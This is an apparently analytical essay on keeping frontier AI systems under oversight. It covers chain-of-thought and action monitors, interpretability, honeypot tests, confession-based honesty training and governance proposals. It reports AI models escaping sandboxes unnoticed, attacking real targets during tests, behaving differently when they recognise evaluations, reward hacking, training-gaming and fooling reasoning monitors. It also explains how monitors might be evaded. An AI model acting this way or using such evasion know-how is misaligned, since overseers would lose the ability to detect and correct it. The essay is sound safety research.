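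People who expect written reasoning to last can point out that opaque serial depth has so far grown slowly in open models, and that OpenAI puts its current frontier models within a factor of two of GPT-4 on this measure. Developers also might not use the best-performing design. Schulz notes that they might decline to train or deploy models that are harder to make safe, whether voluntarily or under pressure from governments. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for serial reasoning until interpretability can provide similar insight. Frontier developers founded the Forum, an industry body, so its advice carries some weight, but it isn't binding.

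The two sides disagree mainly about what developers will do if latent designs turn out to be more efficient than text. A company that kept to text could, for example, need three times the computing power to match a competitor that switched. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a latent design that efficient exists. Redwood Research wants each company to publish how it would trade performance against monitorability, and roughly what share of its research compute and staff goes into latent designs. Those who expect text to survive would have reason to change their minds if that share were large and growing, and the other side would have reason to change theirs if companies had tried latent designs at scale and dropped them because the gains were small.

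Redwood also suggests testing the models themselves. A company would measure what its models can do without written reasoning, score this on a general index of capability, and compare it with their overall score. Suppose past models gained five points without written reasoning for every ten points they gained overall. If a new design gained ten points on both measures, reasoning would be moving out of the text much faster than it did in past models.

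A further question, a conceptual one, is how much oversight would be lost in a switch to latent reasoning. Schulz's definition of a reasoning model includes designs such as COCONUT, as long as somebody can translate their intermediate steps into readable language. On this view, latent reasoning ends chain-of-thought monitoring only if those steps can't be translated. But such translations can be wrong, so this argument depends on how the dispute about interpretability is resolved.

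For models due in the next year or so, the case that written reasoning will last seems stronger, because the measured depth of current models is still far below what thousands of latent steps would produce. That measurement is a weak guide to later models, since one developer could change its design in a single release. Written reasoning could also lose much of its value without disappearing. GPT-6 Astra still writes out its reasoning, but it can solve much harder problems without doing so than earlier models could.

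### Can action monitoring prevent enough harm?

According to UK AISI, the answer to this question affects whether developers can rely on safeguards that operate while a model is in use, such as blocking a suspicious action, undoing it or making the model try again. If those safeguards aren't enough, developers also need stronger evidence beforehand that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably tries to do what people intend.

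Schulz distinguishes two kinds of safety case that correspond to the two positions. In a control case, the developer argues that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe because something would stop it. In a trustworthiness case, the developer accepts that the system could cause one and presents evidence that it reliably won't. Control is appealing because most kinds of serious harm require the model to act outside itself, such as by sending a file or running a command, and a monitor can stop that action without anyone knowing the model's motives.

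The control side can take some encouragement from experience. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the attack Mythos 5 attempted during AISI's test. Taylor and his co-authors think developers could probably have prevented some past oversight failures by applying existing techniques. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, expects agents to keep fulfilling requests in unexpected and sometimes damaging ways. In CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, he argues that people need to be ready to undo the results.

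Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, puts more emphasis on alignment in the same report. One of Anthropic's models had been told that it would have no internet access during a test, and it stopped of its own accord when it realised it was on the open internet. She regards this as an example of alignment. A monitor might have stopped the model too, but only after noticing the problem. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, doubts that developers would notice in time, arguing that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the abilities of AI systems.

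According to Redwood Research, an agent that can reason unobserved can take the time to plan an action that looks ordinary. The encouraging results for action monitoring come mostly from models that had to do much of their planning in text, often with a monitor reading it. If written reasoning became uninformative, the same action monitor might face better-planned misbehaviour, and both channels would then weaken together even though the action log hadn't changed.

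Both sides can cite AISI's December results. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for models tested earlier. The newest model in the study, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32 percent. But the monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated operations, so stronger containment may still force a model to act conspicuously.

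The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it carried out an attempt in all the remaining runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the model's refusals, even though AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The refusal rate may differ in real use, because the model may refuse for reasons specific to the test.

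A simple calculation shows why neither side can ignore the other's evidence. If a company's agents attempt N harmful actions a year, the safeguards fail to stop a share m of them, and each success does an amount of harm h, then the expected harm is

N × m × h.

Monitoring lowers m, the share of attempts that succeed, and alignment lowers N, the number of attempts. If monitoring fails to stop 1 percent of attempts, ten attempts a year produce an average of one success per decade, while 1,000 attempts a year produce ten successes every year. Ten successes a year may be tolerable if each one deletes a file that has a good backup, because h, the harm per success, is small. Ten attacks a year on a power grid would not be tolerable, so the company would need evidence about how often its agents attempt them.

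Supporters of control should lose confidence in it if undetected escapes from well-protected sandboxes keep rising even with the best monitors a developer can afford. Sceptics should become more confident in it if several generations of more capable models fail to get past action monitors even when testers try hard to help them. Neither result would settle the longer-term question, because once reviewers can no longer judge an agent's work, a monitor may record every action without being able to identify which ones to stop.

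### Can interpretability become a dependable backstop?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the hopeful case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high chance of revealing problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would diagnose a fault, treat it through training and then scan the model again, roughly as doctors use an MRI. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, but he also warned that interpretability might not advance fast enough to keep up with the models' growing abilities.

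His evidence included an experiment in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The argument is that a model's behaviour can mislead an observer, but the computation that produces the behaviour has to be somewhere in the network.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* the following month. He doesn't expect interpretability, or methods based only on behaviour, to become reliable enough to rule out deception in a very capable model. Current tools capture only part of what a network computes, and researchers have no ground truth for the rest, so a search that finds no deception can't show that there is none. Nanda still thinks the work is worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

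Amodei and Nanda disagree partly because they have different standards in mind. A scan that found 80 percent of hidden flaws would detect "most model problems", as Amodei hopes, but it would fall far short of ruling out deception. They also interpret the same shortfall differently. Amodei's essay mentions that researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. Amodei thought finding the rest was largely a matter of scaling up methods that already worked. Nanda's argument implies that an overseer would most need to look among the features still missing.

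Nanda and Amodei later moved somewhat closer together. In December 2025, Nanda and his team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why they stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks in full. They now prefer methods whose usefulness they can measure on practical tasks, and they try the simplest first. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, still gives interpretability an important role, because a model that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere, but presents it alongside careful training, monitoring in use and legislation. Both now describe interpretability as part of a larger defence, though Amodei remains more ambitious about what it could eventually show.

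Results since then have been mixed. Probes work well enough for Google to use in its products, but white-box tools gave the investigating agent in AuditBench little help overall. Taylor and colleagues call white-box methods a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is nevertheless looking into activation monitoring now that Astra's reasoning has become less informative.

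Audits would need better test cases to change minds. Redwood Research proposes giving auditors models that contain deliberately planted faults and are at least as hard to audit as production models. The faults should resemble ones that real training might cause. Auditors would have to explain what the model does wrong, when and with what motives, and which training conditions produced the fault. If auditors with access to activations consistently did better than equally well-funded auditors without it, that would be strong evidence against the pessimistic view. The optimists would have to reconsider if mature tools kept missing planted faults that later showed up in the model's behaviour.

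Even perfect results would have to cover many cases to show that the tools are dependable. To be 95 percent confident that a tool misses fewer than 1 percent of hidden faults, researchers would need to test it on about 299 independent models without a miss, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. AuditBench has 56 models. If a tool found the fault in every one, researchers could rule out only miss rates above about 5 percent with the same confidence. That calculation treats the 56 models as independent, which is generous because they were built from only 14 behaviours.

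Such an audit wouldn't show how long interpretability might stay useful. A tool could pass on today's models but fail on later models that relied heavily on concepts people don't have. The dispute over non-human concepts is about mechanism, specifically what networks learn, but it matters more for forecasts about highly capable systems than for a probe that looks for cyberattack requests this year.

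### Do honeypots reveal real dispositions?

An alignment honeypot is a controlled scenario, run before deployment, that gives a model a chance to misbehave so that overseers can see whether it does. For example, a tester might leave a password in a file and see whether an agent uses it to read data it isn't permitted to access. The result affects how much developers can rely on alignment tests when deciding whether to release a model.

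Supporters of honeypots value them because they can produce many examples of behaviour that might be too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use. Testers know what the model was allowed to do, and they can change one detail and repeat the scenario. A failure also gives developers something concrete to investigate. Anthropic's response to the Mythos 5 incident reflects this view. According to The Indian Express, the company said that the failures behind the attack were not necessarily specific to cyber incidents and pointed to wider issues with the model's conduct in evaluation settings.

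Sceptics reply that a honeypot may not show how a model behaves outside one. Apollo Research argues that a model that can deceive and can recognise evaluations may try to look harmless during a test and behave differently once deployed. 凤凰网 reports that AISI has found models that changed their performance depending on whether someone was monitoring them. A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the model breaks a rule because it believes that the victim is fictional. Mythos 5 kept attacking even after AISI told it that its target was real, but AISI said this during a test, so the model may not have believed it.

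How much overseers can learn from honeypots depends on whether the model can recognise them. Suppose overseers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is willing to sabotage its users' work. A willing model that doesn't recognise the tests would commit sabotage in 5 percent of them. The overseers run 100 honeypots and see no sabotage. If the model can't recognise the tests, a willing one would have had only about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of such a clean record, so the overseers can lower their estimate from 10 percent to about 0.07 percent.

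Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a willing model recognises this style of test and behaves well throughout. Its chance of a clean record rises to about 80 percent, and the overseers can lower their estimate only to about 8 percent. Another thousand honeypots of the same style would hardly change that estimate, because the model would recognise those too. A failure is still informative in both cases, unless the model thought the test was a story and was only playing along.

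So the sides disagree most about clean test results, and the factual question is how often models recognise a test and behave differently because of it. They also disagree about whether a model has a single disposition that a test could uncover. A person who would steal only when alone has a stable character, even though it shows only in some settings, but a model's conduct may depend much more on the role it infers from the prompt. If so, testers would learn more by varying the setting and recording when the conduct changes than by looking for a single tendency.

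Developers could test the two views by recording, before release, a ranking of several models by how often each failed a set of honeypots, then monitoring similar tasks in real use to see whether the ranking held. Sceptics would have to give the tests more weight if it held over several releases, and supporters would have to give them less if the models with the cleanest records caused as many real incidents as the others. Rare behaviour would make the comparison slow, and monitors would have to be about equally good at catching each model's failures.

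Taylor and his co-authors recommend research on evaluations that closely resemble real use, which might keep honeypots useful for longer. Those who think honeypots work now and those who expect them to fail may agree about the mechanism and disagree only about how soon models will be able to tell the best imitations from real use.

### Does training for honesty carry over to deployment?

Developers could try to create a new source of evidence by training models to report on themselves. AISI's report gives confessions as an example. Taylor notes that most of these methods are at an early stage, but that many of the experts interviewed thought the methods could, with enough effort, become central to oversight as models come to depend less on written reasoning.

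OpenAI described this method in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After a model gives its ordinary answer, it is asked for a confession, a second output listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it followed them. A language model judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a coding task therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and can earn more by admitting what it did.

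The separation is meant to remove the usual reason for lying. If a developer punished the model for what it admitted, training would favour silence, as it can when developers penalise the chain of thought. The method works as long as the easiest way to earn the honesty reward is to report misconduct rather than hide it convincingly. OpenAI thinks this is plausible, especially for flagrant misconduct, where a false account is hard to keep up.

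The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations outside its confession training. The tests covered factual errors, disobeyed instructions, reward hacking and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. When the model misbehaved in its answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke the rules without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases.

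This figure measures concealed misconduct as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't show how much of the misconduct was concealed. A model that misbehaved in 44 percent of cases and concealed a tenth of them would score 4.4 percent, as would a model that misbehaved in 8.8 percent of cases and concealed half. An overseer deciding whether to trust a confession needs to know what share of misconduct goes unconfessed.

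Optimists can point out that these tests differed from the training tasks, so some honesty carried over. Anthropic's work on reflections also supports them, since Claude Haiku 4.5 became more honest even in tests where nobody asked it to reflect. A model also has information about its own work that a monitor would have to reconstruct. If it could learn to report this honestly across tasks, overseers would gain a channel that might improve as models become more capable.

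Pessimists worry that the model learns something narrower. The judge can reward only what it can assess. If it can check whether code passes its tests but not why the model chose a certain approach, an honest explanation and a plausible but false one earn the same reward. Training may then teach the model to admit only what the judge would find anyway. The model can also recognise a request for a confession, so it could learn to be frank only after that request. This could happen without any plan to deceive. A model that did have such a plan might confess to small faults during training to avoid being changed, which AISI calls training-gaming.

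AISI's tests of cheating showed that models' self-reports are a poor check without honesty training. That explains why developers want to train for honesty, but it doesn't show that the training would work.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research gives a more general reason for caution in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. He cites research in which a model rationalised more in its reasoning, and became better at fooling a monitor that read it, as its true incentives moved away from its stated values during reinforcement learning. Schoen therefore finds messy, jargon-filled reasoning more reassuring than polished reasoning, since the mess suggests that training has put little pressure on the model to make its thoughts look acceptable. A polished confession could deserve the same suspicion, although the judge of a confession rewards the model for admitting faults rather than for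 appearing to behave well.

The disagreement is about which rule a model learns when "be honest" and "satisfy the judge" earn nearly the same reward. Researchers can test this with cases where the two rules lead to different confessions. They could arrange for a model to misbehave in ways that only a log hidden from the judge records, and compare how often it confesses to these and to misconduct the judge could easily find. If the model confessed to 90 percent of the detectable cases but only 40 percent of the others, it would have learned mainly to satisfy the judge. Similar rates would be good evidence of a broader habit of honesty, particularly if the model also told ordinary users about problems without being asked to confess.

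The test should also include innocent models, because false confessions, like those in AuditBench, take up investigators' time just as false alarms do. Such an experiment could settle much of the dispute for present models. For systems whose work no judge can check, researchers would have to rely on the habit extending beyond the cases they had been able to test.

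## How should that disagreement affect the choice of oversight methods?

Developers have to choose their monitors before anyone settles these disputes, and an engineer working on one channel can't work on another at the same time. An oversight portfolio is the set of channels and methods an overseer uses, together with the resources each receives. A developer can often choose a sensible portfolio without knowing which experts are right, because many different forecasts lead to the same choice.

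### Two portfolios and one uncertain forecast

Suppose a developer must choose between spending nearly all of its oversight budget on reading the chain of thought and dividing that budget among reasoning, actions and activations. The detection rates below are invented.

| Portfolio | Misbehaviour detected if text reasoning persists | Misbehaviour detected if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-heavy | 90% | 20% |
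| Mixed | 80% | 60% |

If p is the probability that text reasoning persists, the expected detection rates are

CoT-heavy: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

Mixed: 0.8p + 0.6(1 − p).

The CoT-heavy portfolio has the higher expected detection only if p, the probability that text reasoning persists, exceeds 0.8. At 0.8, both portfolios have an expected detection rate of 76 percent. The threshold is high because the CoT-heavy portfolio gains 10 percentage points if text reasoning persists but loses 40 if it doesn't.

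Two experts who put the probability at 30 and 70 percent disagree strongly, but on these figures both should choose the mixed portfolio. Experts at 75 and 85 percent should choose different portfolios, though the wrong choice there would do little harm. The CoT-heavy portfolio is ahead by only 2.5 points at 85 percent, compared with being behind by 25 at 30 percent.

Expected detection weights every lost percentage point equally, but a developer may have good reason to weight them differently. Agents that escape notice can leave material for later agents to use, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, so twice as many misses may do more than twice the harm. If harm grows with the square of the share missed, the CoT-heavy portfolio is better only when the probability that text reasoning persists exceeds about 94 percent. A developer who considered only the worst case would choose the mixed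 portfolio whatever that probability, because its worst-case detection rate is 60 percent, compared with 20 percent for the CoT-heavy portfolio. That rule is too crude, since it would favor the mixed portfolio even if the chance of losing text reasoning were one in a million.

These results depend on the invented figures. If the mixed portfolio detected only 65 percent while text reasoning persisted, the first threshold would fall from 80 to about 62 percent. Developers would have to estimate all four detection rates, and the two that apply when reasoning is not readable are the hardest to measure.

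### When one event ends several channels

Using several oversight channels gives less protection if they disappear together. Suppose a developer relies on three channels, each with a 50 percent chance of lasting. If they are independent, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent.

Now suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an event that would end all three, while each channel still has a 50 percent chance overall. Without the event, each must then last with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 71 percent. The chance that at least one lasts is

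0.7 × (1 − 0.286³) ≈ 0.68.

The risk of losing all three channels has risen from 12.5 to about 32 percent, although no single channel has become less likely to last. The chance that at least one lasts is therefore about 68 percent. Adding a fourth channel that the same event would end raises that chance only to about 70 percent, and adding more such channels can't raise it further. Replacing one of the three with a channel that the event can't affect raises the original 68 percent to about 82 percent, even if the new channel also has only a 50 percent chance of lasting.

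One such event could be a switch to models that reason and exchange messages in vectors. This would make both the chain of thought and communication between agents harder to read at the same time, and developers would probably have to rebuild their probes. Network logs would still record connections, but they might also reveal less.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely the channels are to decline together. AISI rated each pathway separately. Taylor would like researchers to investigate which monitoring approaches are likely to degrade together for the same reasons. Until they do, a developer can at least list what would make each channel stop working and look for causes they share.

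### Using, preserving, measuring and replacing

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* makes four high-level recommendations, each involving a different kind of spending: deploy a diverse set of existing techniques, track the properties that oversight depends on, preserve oversight by design, and do research on fallbacks. The table applies them to written reasoning.

| Kind of spending | Example | When it achieves little |
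|---|---|---|
| Using the channel | Paying for a model that reads agents' reasoning | The text no longer reveals anything useful |
| Preserving it | Keeping the reasoning hidden from the graders that set rewards | Something else makes the text uninformative anyway |
| Measuring its decline | Testing what each new model can do without writing | Nobody would act on the result |
| Developing a replacement | Improving white-box tools or training for honesty | The replacement fails for the same reason as the text |

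A company could spend heavily on CoT monitors and still do nothing to keep the text informative. Keeping it informative often takes little compute, but it can mean giving up a more efficient design. These efforts also have limits if OpenAI's November findings hold, because models will need text less as pretraining improves, even when their developer rejects latent reasoning.

Preserving chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability may still be worth more later than it is now. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo expect that CoT monitoring could become increasingly important for public safety and national security as AI systems take on higher-stakes work. A company that bases its decision only on this year's incidents would overlook that benefit.

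An oversight plan can include both preserving a channel and developing its replacement. Suppose written reasoning will stop being useful in two years and white-box tools that could replace it are four years away. If preservation keeps written reasoning useful for an extra year and more research delivers the tools a year sooner, the tools will be ready just in time. Either effort alone would leave a one-year gap. AISI's priorities for fallback research are honesty training, white-box methods, control of agents through action monitoring, and more realistic evaluations. These priorities are themselves diversified, though the 25 experts AISI interviewed do not necessarily endorse them.

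Measurement is useful only if the developer can act on the result in time. Suppose text reasoning lasts for one year and then fails. Over two years, the mixed portfolio in the earlier example detects 70 percent of misbehaviour on average. A developer who keeps the CoT-heavy portfolio throughout detects 55 percent, and one who switches to the mixed portfolio six months after the failure detects 65 percent. Switching detects more than using the mixed portfolio from the start only if it happens less than three months after the failure, which is little time to notice the decline, agree that it is real and get new monitors working. A developer who wants to rely mainly on text reasoning while it lasts should therefore keep the other monitors running at a small scale.

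### Choices that are hard to reverse

A company can change a monitor's threshold in an afternoon, or stop paying for a second monitor and bring it back the next month. Mistakes in these decisions do some harm, but they don't remove future options.

An architecture is much harder to change once a company depends on it. The company can't simply copy the weights of a model that reasons in vectors into a design that reasons in text, so going back would mean training another model. By then it may have built its training software and products around the new design, and customers may not accept a weaker model. This is why Redwood Research's proposed reviews would include internal prototypes.

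Training on a monitor's signal has a similar problem. A developer can remove a penalty from the reward at any time, but can't easily tell which of its effects remain in the weights. It is safer to return to a version saved before the penalty was added. If a training run began penalising suspicious reasoning on day 10 and engineers discovered this on day 50, they would have to repeat 40 days of training. Other models might also have learned from text the affected model wrote.

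Developers keep more options open by holding a monitor out of training and by keeping logs. They can still train on the monitor later, but once they have trained a model against it, they can't restore the monitor's independence for that model. Similarly, they can delete logs they have kept but can't recover logs they never made.

Waiting also has drawbacks. A company that postpones an efficient architecture for a year pays more for computation and may lose customers to a competitor. Leaving a signal out of training may leave a fault in the model that training on that signal could have fixed. These drawbacks are a reason to set a date or a test for reconsidering the decision, but a poor reason to make the irreversible choice before studying its effects.

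### When should a safety argument expire?

A safety case that is correct when written can be wrong six months later if the oversight properties it relies on no longer hold. AISI recommends that developers state which of these properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire".

In practice, each claim could carry an expiry condition. These are illustrations:

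| Claim | Evidence to keep collecting | When the claim expires |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't plan a network intrusion without writing | Tests of unwritten reasoning on each new model | The result passes a limit fixed in advance |
| A probe detects false reports of completed work | Its detection rate on planted cases | The weights change, until the probe passes again |
| Audits predict conduct in real use | How often the model recognises tests, and comparisons with real sessions | Recognition rises above a limit, or the comparisons diverge |
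| Agents in separate runs can't communicate | Searches of shared services for unexpected messages | Anyone finds an unauthorised exchange |

A calendar date alone would be a poor condition, because models can change abruptly. In AISI's test of unwritten mathematical reasoning, the length of problems that models could solve rose from about six minutes to 40 with GPT-6 Astra. Suppose, for illustration, that a model able to solve 60-minute problems silently could also plan a dangerous intrusion silently. A 30-minute limit would have looked cautious when the best model was at six minutes, but another sevenfold jump from just below that limit would reach about 210 minutes. To leave room for such a jump, the developer would have to set the limit below nine minutes.

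The expiry condition must also cover a monitor that still runs but no longer gives useful information. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommended that operators have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they also advise checking that monitors, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. A probe that has drifted during training causes no outage, so someone has to test it on cases with known answers. If its detection rate had fallen from 95 to 60 percent, it would miss about eight of 20 planted cases instead of one.

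When a claim expires, the developer also has to act, for example by pausing a training run, restricting an agent's permissions or delaying a release until it has other evidence. If the developer decides what to do only after seeing the result, a team that has already promised a release date can easily argue for an exception.

### Who would act, and on what evidence?

OpenAI has started to attach such requirements to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings complexity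 that is hard to foresee.

Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block further progress. Graders should penalise attempts to exploit test environments, but automated graders should not see the model's reasoning. Training would therefore penalise a model's actions without using its written reasoning. Developers should also store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, and high-priority alerts should be able to pause a run automatically.

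The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI has since written that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This arrangement gives identifiable people the authority to act, although they belong to the organisation whose releases they may delay.

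Redwood's proposal would bring in outsiders earlier. It covers general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months before. Companies would report those models' opaque serial depth, a measure of how much unwritten reasoning a design permits, and third parties would verify the figures. Redwood thinks interviews with employees and a way for staff to report false claims to the verifiers could be enough, even if the verifiers don't see the designs.

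A significant increase in depth, or a new technique for increasing it, could trigger a fresh review. Each company would also publish what evidence would convince it that a suspect architecture is as monitorable as the old one. This is useful because a company could otherwise choose its standard of proof after seeing the results. But Redwood doesn't give a number for what counts as a significant increase, and its proposal would let a company accept a loss of monitorability as long as it disclosed the tradeoff.

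In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue more firmly that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, people's ability to examine a system. They start from the incidents of 2026, which included the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic agents submitting a false tip to a real police department.

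On a strict reading, this requires developers to keep their systems scrutable, whatever they would gain by giving that up. It would then be wrong to base the whole decision on expected detection. A mixed portfolio might detect most misbehaviour but leave investigators unable to explain why an agent had harmed someone, and a court or regulator may need that explanation to decide who is responsible. It is hard to decide how much scrutability to require. Present models do some reasoning that nobody can read, so requiring complete scrutability would rule them out, while a weaker requirement needs a measurable minimum.

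AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and that dangers now appear earlier, during development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the document as technical guidance for gaps that appear during training and evaluation. AISI hopes that common practices worked out with developers could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to mandate requirements. Developing practices this way is slower than setting a rule, but a rule written now might lock in a measure that researchers abandon within a year.

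| Proposal | Who would act | What would trigger a change |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's four recommendations | Developers | A property that a safety claim relies on weakens, or a forecast shows that it will |
| Redwood Research's disclosures | Developers, with third parties checking their reports | A near-frontier model has much greater opaque serial depth |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The developer's research, safety and security teams | A model passes a blocking threshold, or a monitor raises a critical alert |
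| The US agencies' practices | The operator's senior leadership | An agent acts outside its limits, or a control or monitor fails |

These proposals fit together reasonably well because they apply at different times. Redwood's trigger could apply while a design is still a prototype, OpenAI's during training, and the agencies' mostly after something has failed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies also want leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a run starts or resumes. But all of these measures are voluntary, and none of the triggers would let an outsider stop a run.

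AISI's pause of its highest-risk cyber evaluations is an example of a change with stated conditions. AISI paused them after Mythos 5 attacked real people during its tests, and committed to tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations before resuming them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had made all three changes and could resume most evaluation activity. Outsiders could compare that decision with AISI's commitments. An incident prompted the pause, though, and a policy for declining oversight channels has to work before an incident happens.

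### What does a portfolio cost?

The best public estimate of how much compute monitoring uses comes from OpenAI. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the estimate, which is that the company's system adds 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. Inference is the computation a model does when it runs, as opposed to when it learns. If a company's agents and monitors share a fixed number of chips, monitoring all of the agents' inference at a 20 percent overhead leaves about 83 percent of the capacity for the agents. If the company monitors only 30 percent of its inference, the overhead on the total is 6 percent.

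The estimate dates from August 2026 and covers the probes, which check every token, together with the automated investigators, so it doesn't show what one more channel would add. Probes take little compute, so most of the expense probably comes from the investigators. The estimate also leaves out the time people spend answering alerts. Separately, Help Net Security reports that tightening security by moving to safer research environments caused significant costs and delays, and that many training and evaluation workloads were still on hold in August.

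Whether monitoring is worth the expense depends on the damage it prevents. Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on monitored inference, and monitoring adds $10 million. If the monitors stop 50 harmful actions a year that would otherwise have succeeded, they are worth the expense when the average action would have done more than $200,000 of damage. The company may still decide against them, because others bear much of the damage. Hugging Face, for example, did not choose how OpenAI monitored its agents. Governments and customers therefore have a reason to care about a developer's portfolio of oversight methods even when the developer considers it too expensive.

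### Does diversification spread effort too thinly?

Ten engineers who each build a different monitor could easily produce ten poor ones. A probe needs good training data, and an action monitor needs someone who understands the systems where agents work. The earlier example already allows for some of this loss, since the mixed portfolio detects 80 percent instead of 90 while text reasoning persists. If dividing the work lowered detection by 30 points instead of 10, the CoT-heavy portfolio would do better at any probability of persistence above about 57 percent.

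The objection is a good reason not to use every available method, but a weaker reason not to add one or two channels that fail for different reasons. Some of the work also serves several channels. Engineers can test a probe and an action monitor on the same staged cases and send alerts from both to the same response team. This saves money but creates a common point of failure if the team is overloaded.

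Developers can also emphasize different protections at different stages. OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access in deployment. A small company that rents a model, and so can't read its activations, may do better to keep good records of its agents' actions and ask the developer about other forms of oversight.

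### Privacy

Every additional record of an agent's work can contain personal information. An agent that answers email will have private messages in its transcript, and the same details may appear in its reasoning and memory. Stored activations are not anonymous either, because the model computed them from the same text.

Preserving evidence can conflict with deleting personal data. AISI wants logs sufficient to reproduce concerning behaviour, and OpenAI suggests write-once storage to stop agents or staff from altering transcripts. But a customer may have a legal right to have data erased, which is difficult if nobody can change the record. One solution is to encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and destroy the key when the data must be erased. The log would still show that an entry had existed, but investigators could no longer read it.

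A developer can reduce the risk further by running a probe on live activations and keeping only the score, or by deleting routine sessions after a few weeks and keeping flagged ones. Both choices lose some evidence. For example, a company that deletes unflagged sessions after a month won't be able to trace a pattern that takes a year to appear. The conflict is smaller in training runs and evaluations, where most of the data doesn't have to come from real people, so developers have less reason to keep incomplete records.

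### False assurance

Diversification can be dangerous because a clean result from four channels seems much stronger than a clean result from one. In the three-channel example, a developer who assumed the channels failed independently would estimate a 12.5 percent chance of losing all of them, when the true chance was about 32 percent. The extra monitors would still be useful, but the developer might give its agents access that only the lower estimate could justify.

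Testing the whole portfolio on staged cases is a better response than using a single channel, whose overseers can also be overconfident and have less evidence that might correct them. Some of these tests can be run with one monitor switched off to see what the others miss. Individual companies will see few real cases in which several monitors fail at once. The US agencies ask developers to voluntarily share information about incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, which could help researchers find out which monitors tend to fail together.

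Having a fallback may also tempt a developer to give up a channel too soon. A company that has invested in probes might decide that it no longer needs readable reasoning and adopt a design that reasons in latent states. But if it has tested the probes only on models that reason in text, it doesn't know how well they would work on the new design. Before scaling that design up, it could train a small prototype, plant faults in it and require the probes to find them. If they failed, the company would still have a model whose reasoning it could read.
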